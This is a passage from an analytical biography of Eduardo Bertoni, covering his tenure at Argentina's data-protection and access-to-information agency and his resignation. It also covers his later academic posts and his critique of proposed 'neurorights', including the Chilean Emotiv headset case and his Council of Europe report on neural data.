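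In the agency's Resolution 1/2020, Bertoni accepted that the man had probably suffered significant harm, but rejected the appeal. He doubted that the decision belonged to the man's private life, since it came from a public university. He reasoned that people have an interest in knowing whether such universities discipline students fairly, and that an outsider such as a journalist could not check this without knowing who the student was. He also argued that employers and the public needed protection from someone who might falsely claim to be qualified.

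The argument about employers is strong if the allegations were true, but a criminal case against the man was still pending. The argument about journalists is weaker because a journalist could have requested the full decision from the university under the access law, even if it no longer appeared in searches for the man's name.

### What the public knew, and what CELE thought

In September 2019 Bertoni published the results of a survey carried out that April and June. It found that 39% of respondents knew they had a right to access public information, and 34% knew of their right to data protection. Almost 90% thought their data protection rights were important, but only 22% knew how to complain about a violation.

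Two-thirds of those who knew about the right of access said they had used it, which would be about a quarter of the population. That is hard to believe, because the agency had counted only 4,421 requests to the national executive by the end of 2018. Many respondents were probably thinking of ordinary enquiries at a public office.

In an assessment for CELE published the same month, Del Campo and Serra praised the agency's statistics on requests, its training for officials and its time limits on keeping information classified. But in almost two years the agency had not used its power to sanction public bodies that broke the access law, and had done little more than name them on its website. It had received 427 complaints by July 2019, whereas Chile's equivalent had received more than 1,600 in its first year. They also found that the agency had run no public awareness campaigns and had left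 much of the coordination to the interior ministry, which was itself subject to the law.

Del Campo now directed the centre Bertoni had founded, so the criticism is unlikely to have come from hostility. Bertoni partly agreed with it. He wrote in his own column that people cannot fully exercise a right they do not know about, and that the agency had to redouble its efforts to inform them with plain guides, posters in public offices and social media campaigns.

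### Artificial intelligence

In a column for *La Nación* on 3 June 2019, Bertoni wrote that the public debate about artificial intelligence focused on thinking machines and lost jobs and overlooked the personal data that AI systems use. He said people used the term for different things, including mass data collection, algorithms and machines that learn, but all of them involved personal data.

He pointed to international work his agency had taken part in. In October 2018 the annual conference of data protection authorities had adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, which the agency had co-sponsored and helped to draft. The declaration called on developers to consider ethics and privacy from the start of a project. Early in 2019 the committee that advises on Convention 108 had issued guidelines asking developers to account for their algorithms and give regulators the means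 to monitor them. The Argentine government was then preparing a national AI plan and had invited the agency to the discussions. Bertoni wanted the plan to make clear that existing data protection law applies whatever the technology.

The 2018 bill was more specific about automated decisions than the column, which discussed only principles. It would have let people object to a decision made solely by automated means if it had harmful legal effects or seriously affected them, and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. They could not object if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their express consent. These exceptions would probably have covered many decisions by banks and online services.

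### Resignation and a long vacancy

Bertoni resigned on 19 October 2020, effective 1 January 2021, about twenty months before his term was due to end. The lawyers Beccar Varela and Rosati (2020), in *Data Protection and Access to Public Information*, reported that he would join the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights (IIHR) in Montevideo, but gave no reason for his departure.

In February 2021 the government proposed Gustavo Fuertes, a lawyer, to succeed Bertoni. In its notice in the Boletín Oficial (2021), the official gazette, the government stressed his long public-sector experience. ADC objected that he had worked mainly in consumer protection and had shown no significant expertise in data protection or access to information. His closest experience was running a provincial do-not-call register for telemarketing.

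At the hearing on 23 March, every speaker opposed Fuertes, according to Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Proyecto de Declaración* (2021), a draft declaration criticising the delay. The government then had seven days to appoint him or propose someone else, and did neither. An agency official stood in as director under a 2018 resolution that Bertoni's agency had written only for temporary absences. The government appointed a new director by *Decreto 110/2022* (2022) on 9 March 2022, more than fourteen months after Bertoni left.

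## Human rights institute, university posts and writing on technology, 2021 to 2026

After resigning from the agency, Bertoni joined the Montevideo office of the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights (IIHR) in 2021. The institute does research and training. Unlike the Inter-American Court, it cannot judge cases, nor can it order a ministry to release a file, which Bertoni could do at the agency.

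Sources differ on his title. Beccar Varela and Rosati called him the office's alternate representative when they reported the move. Later biographies call him its representative, including one in a book of commentaries from the Chilean foundation Fundación Kamanau (2024). American University Washington College of Law wrote in *Eduardo Bertoni Joins AUWCL as Director of the Center for Human Rights* that he led the office. He probably started as the alternate and took charge later, but the later biographies may have just left out "alternate", as biographies tend to do. He left in December 2023.

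While he directed the agency, Bertoni also taught law at the University of Buenos Aires and was a Global Clinical Professor at New York University School of Law, according to DPLF, whose board he joined in 2020.

In 2024 Bertoni became director of the Center for Human Rights and Humanitarian Law at American University in Washington, appointed by the law school's dean, Roger Fairfax. The center, then about thirty years old, worked with students, faculty and lawyers from other countries on human rights projects. On his appointment, Bertoni said that human rights were "at risk today" and that he hoped to help protect fundamental freedoms globally from the center. Much of his work since then has been on the law governing devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nerves.

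### The Chilean headset case

Bertoni traces his interest in these devices to *Joe 90*, a children's television series of the late 1960s. In the series, a machine with electrodes gives a boy spy the knowledge of a trained pilot within minutes. In 2021, Bertoni told readers of the Uruguayan newspaper *El País* that he had wanted that machine as a child.

Real devices do much less. The most common consumer products use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software can use these signals to estimate the wearer's attention, tiredness and, to some extent, mood.

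Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and others have campaigned since 2017 for "neurorights", new human rights to protect the brain and the data it produces. Also in 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four such rights: cognitive liberty (control over one's own mental processes), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. An October 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to regulate the use of science and technology on people and especially to protect "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it".

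Guido Girardi, the senator who had led the reform, later tested it. He bought an Insight, an EEG headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and received it in March 2023. He had to open an account on Emotiv's servers to see his brain data. According to Girardi, the company refused to delete his recordings when he tried to close the account, and said it was keeping them for scientific and historical research. Emotiv replied that it complied with Chilean law and with the stricter European data protection rules. It also argued that anonymized data were statistics it could use freely.

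Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. It held that Emotiv's answer overlooked the prior, express, free and informed consent that a Chilean law on research with human beings requires, and that a company cannot collect data for one purpose and use them for another without the person's knowledge and approval. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete all its data on Girardi and told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the headset could be imported. Emotiv promised to delete the data and temporarily stopped selling in Chile, according to an article that the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences reposted. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*.

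### Bertoni's case against neurorights

The Neurorights Foundation, which promotes the new rights, presents the judgment as a landmark that upheld them. Bertoni concluded from the same judgment that people do not need new rights against these technologies and should learn to use the ones they have. He made this argument in a column for the Mexican newspaper *El Universal*, and Fundación Kamanau reprinted the column in its book.

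His main evidence was the Court's list of international texts, which includes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and UNESCO declarations on science, the human genome and bioethics. He then matched each possible harm with an existing right. Reading someone's brain activity affects privacy, altering it affects personal identity and self-determination, and mental enhancement that only some people can afford raises a problem of equality. The UN covenant on civil and political rights already protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and in 2018 the UN's free-expression rapporteur, David Kaye, said that forced neurological interventions violate that right.

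On brain data, Bertoni relied on principles that the OAS's Inter-American Juridical Committee adopted in March 2023. Because the principles treat brain data as personal data, he concluded that all data protection law should apply to it.

He also objected to the word "neurorights", asking why, if the brain needs its own rights, there should not also be "cardiorights" for the heart or "hepatorights" for the liver. Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, who showed that people use words to do things as well as to describe them, he argued that naming a new kind of right implies that somebody has to create it. This suggests that people have no protection now, he argued, which can weaken existing protections. In an English version of the column, *Do we have rights that protect us from the use of Neuro-technologies?* (Bertoni, 2024), he named Mexico, Chile and Brazil as countries pursuing reforms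 that he considered hardly necessary.

Bertoni does not oppose regulation. He pointed out that governments regulate nuclear technology heavily without having created nuclear rights. He wants regulators to distinguish devices that enter the body from those that do not, and devices that only record nerve activity from those that can change it. He would also treat the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) differently from the peripheral nerves in the rest of the body. He did not explain in the column what rules should follow from these distinctions. The first two are easy to defend, because an implant carries surgical risks that a headband does not, and a device that alters brain activity can do harm even if it stores no data.

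The best reply to Bertoni is that Girardi won in Chile, which had already added a constitutional protection for brain data in 2021, a step Bertoni considers unnecessary. Carlos Amunátegui, a Chilean law professor writing in the same book, describes the judgment as an application of that protection. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, also reported that the ruling rested on it. Bertoni mentioned that the Court had cited Chilean law, but did not tell his readers that this included the new protection. The international texts also support his argument less than he suggested. The Court cited them for the general point that science and human rights are connected, and did not hold that they protect brain recordings.

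Still, Emotiv's defence failed because of an ordinary rule about consent to research that is not specific to the brain. Without the 2021 amendment, a court could have reached the same result by relying on consent and the right to privacy. The case therefore shows that a specific guarantee is useful to a claimant, but not that claimants would lose without one.

Supporters of neurorights also argue that general rights are too imprecise for what these devices can do. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, said that advances in brain science create "unique threats to mental privacy and freedom of thought". Bertoni's joke about the heart is not a reply to this argument, because a heart monitor cannot record what someone is thinking about.

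But many scholars share his worry about diluting existing rights. In the Kamanau book, Diego Borbón, a researcher at Colombia's Universidad Externado, listed several academic critics and favoured precise legislation, such as a 2022 Argentine bill that would require consent and a court order before anyone used brain technology in criminal proceedings. Muñoz and Marinaro (2025), in *Habeas Cogitationem*, proposed another approach, a new court action to enforce the existing right to freedom of thought. It resembles habeas data, which gave people a practical way to enforce their privacy, and Bertoni's objection to multiplying rights would hardly apply to it.

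### Advising the Council of Europe

Bertoni developed his position in a report for the committee that oversees Convention 108, the data protection treaty Argentina joined while he ran the agency. He wrote it with Ienca, who had helped propose neurorights, and they presented it in Strasbourg in June 2024.

The two men's views were closer than this suggests, because Ienca had described his neurorights partly as updated versions of existing rights. In *The Privacy and Data Protection Implication of the use of Neurotechnology*, Bertoni and Ienca (2024) agreed that lawyers should interpret and apply existing rights rigorously before anyone creates new ones. They wrote that human rights law is too general for detailed rules about devices, so national legislation should supply them. They warned of "rights inflation", in which people treat every moral aim as a human right and the idea loses its force.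 Bertoni's own approach runs a different risk, which they called "rights deflation", in which existing rights become so open to interpretation that they lose their moral basis.

The report also weakens his comparison with the heart and liver, because Bertoni and Ienca called neural data a category of their own. Such data can show mental processes before they lead to any behaviour, carry the meaning of thoughts, and reflect a person's awareness of their own thinking. They held that no other kind of data combines all three.

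Bertoni and Ienca discussed at length whether machines can read minds. Researchers had long agreed that brain recordings could show only statistical links, for example between a pattern of activity and a preference. Then, in 2023, scientists at the University of Texas recorded blood flow in the brains of volunteers who listened to podcasts. They used GPT-1, an early language model, to reconstruct the gist of what the volunteers heard or imagined saying. The method worked only if the volunteers cooperated, both in training the system and in using it. Bertoni and Ienca expected newer language models to decode far more. They may be right, though a better language model does not improve the brain scans used as its input.

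Much neural data counts as personal data under Convention 108, but applying the treaty's principles to it is difficult. Organisations may normally use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Bertoni and Ienca admitted that this rule is "nearly inapplicable" to most brain recordings, because nobody can filter out the irrelevant signals. Consent is also a problem, since people cannot easily agree to reveal signals they are unaware of. The treaty's list of especially sensitive data covers health and political or religious beliefs but may leave out emotions that a company detects in order to sell things.

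These substantial concessions make it hard to maintain that people need only know and apply existing law. They do not prove that a new human right is necessary, since clearer rules could fill most of the gaps.

Bertoni and Ienca recommended that states:

- apply all of the Convention's principles to neural data that count as personal data, including people's rights to see, correct and erase them;
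- classify brain technologies by risk, as some laws do for artificial intelligence, and consider banning uses with unacceptable risks;
- allow research on neural data only with consent, or under a law with specific safeguards; and
- consider requiring a "mental data protection impact assessment" before high-risk uses.

In such an assessment, the organisation would describe how its technology works, show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people's rights and propose ways to reduce them. The assessment would also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and facial expressions. Including these data is sensible because a company may be able to tell whether an advertisement excites someone without recording their brain activity.

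The report returned to Bertoni's distinction between central and peripheral nerves, with less success. It suggested that the Convention's principles might not apply to peripheral-nerve data that nobody can connect to an identifiable person. But the treaty's definition depends on whether someone can identify the person, regardless of where the sensor is. Anonymous brain data would also fall outside the treaty, and the report said that such data need separate protection.

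The committee went on to draft guidelines on data protection in neuroscience, with Bertoni and Ienca as its experts and Alessandra Pierucci of Italy's data protection authority as rapporteur. In a February 2026 draft, the Council of Europe asked for special attention to human dignity and personal autonomy. The committee's steering group worked on the text in March, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108*. In June the full committee discussed several versions, called for another draft and planned to adopt the guidelines at its November meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). Bertoni's former agency, the AAIP, chaired the committee.

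The guidelines would interpret both the original Convention and its modernised version, Convention 108+. By June 2026, only 34 states had ratified Convention 108+, and it was not yet in force. So for now, some of the stronger protections that Bertoni and Ienca relied on, such as the right to have a say in significant automated decisions, depend on national law.

Bertoni took a softer line in September 2024 in *Neurodata*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press written with Bojana Bellamy, who heads a data policy think tank belonging to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Bellamy and Bertoni (2024) called existing data protection laws "largely sufficient", but said lawmakers should assess whether brain data require additional obligations and rights. They advised lawmakers to regulate particular uses according to risk and to let regulators update the definition of brain data as the technology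 changes.

They also cited a study of 30 companies that sold brain devices to consumers, which found that 60% told customers nothing about how they handled neural data or what rights customers had. Many of the companies were based in countries that already required them by law to disclose this. Bertoni sees this as a reason for better enforcement, since a new right would not help much if regulators failed to enforce it too. Campaigners could answer that a constitutional right lets people go to court themselves, as Girardi did.

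In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General reported to the General Assembly on brain technology in justice systems. He warned that courts could one day use signals from a gaming headset as evidence against its wearer, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). His report called for a ban on coercive and abusive uses and for stronger legal safeguards. Such a ban is compatible with Bertoni's approach because it targets uses of the technology and does not depend on a new right.

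### Self-censorship

In a July 2025 newspaper column, Bertoni argued that open criticism of a government does not prove that speech is free, because self-censorship develops slowly and is hard to see. Critics with large audiences may keep speaking while others decide that a story is not worth the trouble. Mauricio Herrera Ulloa, the Costa Rican reporter, had described this kind of self-censorship to the Inter-American Court in 2004.

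The argument is a sound warning, but it is hard to test. If loud criticism does not count as evidence of freedom, a government's opponents can allege self-censorship whatever the press publishes. Testimony like Herrera Ulloa's is more useful because it connects specific unpublished articles to a specific conviction.
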